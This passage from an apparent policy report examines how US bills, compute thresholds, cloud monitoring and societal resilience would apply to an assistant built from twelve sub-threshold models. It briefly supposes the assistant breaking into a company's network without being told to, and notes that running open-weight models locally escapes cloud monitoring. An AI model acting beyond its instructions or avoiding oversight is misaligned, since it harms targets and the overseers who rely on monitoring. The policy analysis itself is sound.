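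Running open-weight models on privately owned hardware avoids cloud monitoring. De Wachter and colleagues needed only three desktop-class machines to search thousands of software projects for flaws. Ansari treats local use as a gap in coverage and cites the argument that capable open-weight models make cloud-based control partly obsolete.

Cloud monitoring could still catch careless attackers and those who need more computing power than they own, but it would reduce the privacy of many legitimate customers. Goemans and colleagues describe serious legal, technical and commercial obstacles, and present monitoring as an idea to investigate rather than a measure ready for use. Requiring providers to report very large inference jobs would be less intrusive than scanning what customers write, but the calculation above suggests that it would miss a modest attack by a team of small models.

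### What the American bills regulate

Three bills before the US Congress in late 2026 would give the government power to block dangerous models, which goes well beyond current federal law. As Hashim and colleagues describe them, all three would create a regulator in the Commerce Department and a system for evaluating advanced AI. None would override stronger state laws. The bills regulate models and put the duties on the models' developers, so the assistant's builder would probably have no duties under them.

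The SAFE AI Act is the strictest of the three in Hashim and colleagues' assessment. It would place government evaluators inside AI companies to test models before the companies used them internally or released them. The Commerce Secretary could block a model that seemed unacceptably dangerous. A federal testing body, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, could limit how fast companies' models gain capabilities. *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (2026), from the office of Congresswoman Sara Jacobs, also refers to "frontier models" and the companies that make them. The sponsors were still asking experts for comments in November, so the bill could still change to cover multi-model systems.

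The SAFE AI Act would also make developers liable for unintended actions that their models take against other people. This rule would be difficult to apply to a compound system. If the assistant breaks into a company's network without being told to, the orchestrator may have chosen the target, the code-writing model may have written the attack, and an ordinary program may have run it. The bill would need a rule for deciding which model took the action, even if some of them were frontier models.

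Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act would require developers to get approval before releasing an advanced model. Licensing gives the government a clear moment to intervene, but someone could build a multi-model assistant by connecting models that are already available. The builder would not need approval unless the licensing requirement also covered new systems.

The FRONTIER Act combines triggers for models and companies. Hashim and colleagues call the revised version the least prescriptive of the three, with no binding federal safety standards. According to the *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026) from Representative Lori Trahan's office, the original July version covers a model trained with more than 10^26 operations, including later substantial modifications. A "frontier developer" is anyone who has trained or started to train such a model. Stricter duties begin at $50 million in revenue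 and $1 billion in AI development spending over three years.

The spending test applies only to companies that already meet the model test. A company that trained all twelve models would not be a frontier developer under the July version, however much it spent, because its largest model took 9×10^24 operations to train. Officials could raise the compute threshold by regulation, but the summary includes no power to lower it.

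The July bill, *The FRONTIER Act* (2026), addresses combinations in its definition of catastrophic risk. The text published by Trahan's office excludes harm that a frontier model causes "in combination with other software" if the model did not materially contribute. Harm to which the model did contribute materially would still count, even if other models also contributed substantially. The definition also excludes information that is already publicly accessible from a source other than an AI foundation model. A developer therefore couldn't excuse a dangerous answer on the grounds that a rival's model gives the same one, which would limit the gradual rise in accepted risk that comparisons between models can cause.

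Under an earlier federal draft, from June 2026, a company also needed more than $50 million in revenue to count as even an ordinary "frontier developer," according to the Future of Privacy Forum's *Frontier AI Goes Federal*. California and New York use revenue only to identify large frontier developers.

The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act, which Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar introduced in September, would instead outlaw superintelligent AI and systems with certain "precursor" traits, according to a November report in Reason magazine. A ban based on traits could apply to an assembled system as easily as to a single model. But a bill that uses the word "system" may still cover only single models. Biometric Update's *Bill before Congress would push federal oversight into frontier AI* describes an older bill that regulated any "advanced artificial intelligence system"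 but defined the term as a model trained with more than 10^26 operations.

### Keeping model thresholds and adding other measures

Most of these reformers would keep some rules for individual models. Goemans and colleagues want other measures to complement the existing ones, and Ansari regards compute thresholds as necessary but insufficient. Ball and Ramakrishnan would keep model-based rules but give them less emphasis.

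The alternatives to a threshold are expensive, which is a good reason to keep one. Transformer's autumn 2024 article *Abandon compute thresholds at your peril* argued that testing every new model for dangerous abilities would ruin many startups and waste effort on thousands of models that were very unlikely to have them. The argument is even stronger against testing every system, because builders can make many systems from each model. The article also suggested covering any model whose capabilities match those of models above the threshold. Extending that rule to systems would cover an unusually capable assistant without requiring every builder to run a full evaluation, although someone would still have to notice how capable it was.

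Goemans and colleagues cite, in general terms, critics who fear that adding one measure after another will create a patchwork of rules and spread a small number of experts too thinly. The reply is that new rules take years to prepare, and a government that waits until model thresholds have clearly failed will have nothing ready to replace them. This justifies research, voluntary reporting and trial evaluations of compound systems now. It is a weaker argument for binding duties, because nobody has yet shown that a team of sub-threshold models can complete the kind of task the thresholds are meant to prevent.

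Societal resilience helps protect against systems that every other measure misses, because it makes an attack harder to carry out, or its effects easier to survive, whatever AI the attacker used. For example, the US government's AI Action Plan requires federally funded researchers to buy synthetic DNA from companies with strong screening procedures. If all suppliers screened their orders, an attacker would face the same check whether the plan came from one model or several.

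Checkpoints work best against attacks that need scarce materials or pass through a few suppliers. Cyberattacks usually have no such checkpoint, so resilience to them depends on many separate organisations fixing their software and keeping backups. These improvements can take years, and they reduce the damage from dangerous systems without holding anyone responsible for building them.

### The options applied to the assistant

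The same twelve-model assistant could come from a single company that trained every model, kept the weights private and sold access to the result, or from a small builder that downloaded twelve open-weight models and ran them on its own computers. The options treat these cases very differently.

| Option | One company trains all twelve models | A small builder downloads all twelve |
|---|---|---|
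| EU compute threshold | No presumption of systemic risk, since each model took 9×10^24 FLOP | Same result |
| AI Act rules for systems | Duties depend on the use, and the AI Office usually enforces them | Duties depend on the use, and a national authority enforces them |
| Product liability | The company pays for harm from defects | The builder is liable if it sells the assistant, but may be unable to pay |
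| Duties on capable systems | The company tests the whole assistant | The builder tests it, if the regulator knows that it exists |
| Company regulation | Applies if spending passes the trigger | Does not apply |
| Frontier audits | Apply if the assistant is within a year of the best systems | Apply only in part, because the weights are open |
| Cloud monitoring | The company or its cloud provider can monitor every model | Nobody outside sees the activity |
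| SAFE AI, MONITOR and FRONTIER Acts | Probably no duties if the law assesses each model alone | Same result |
| Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act | Applies if the assistant has a banned trait | Same rule, but much harder to enforce |
| Societal resilience | Limits some harm from misuse | Same protection |
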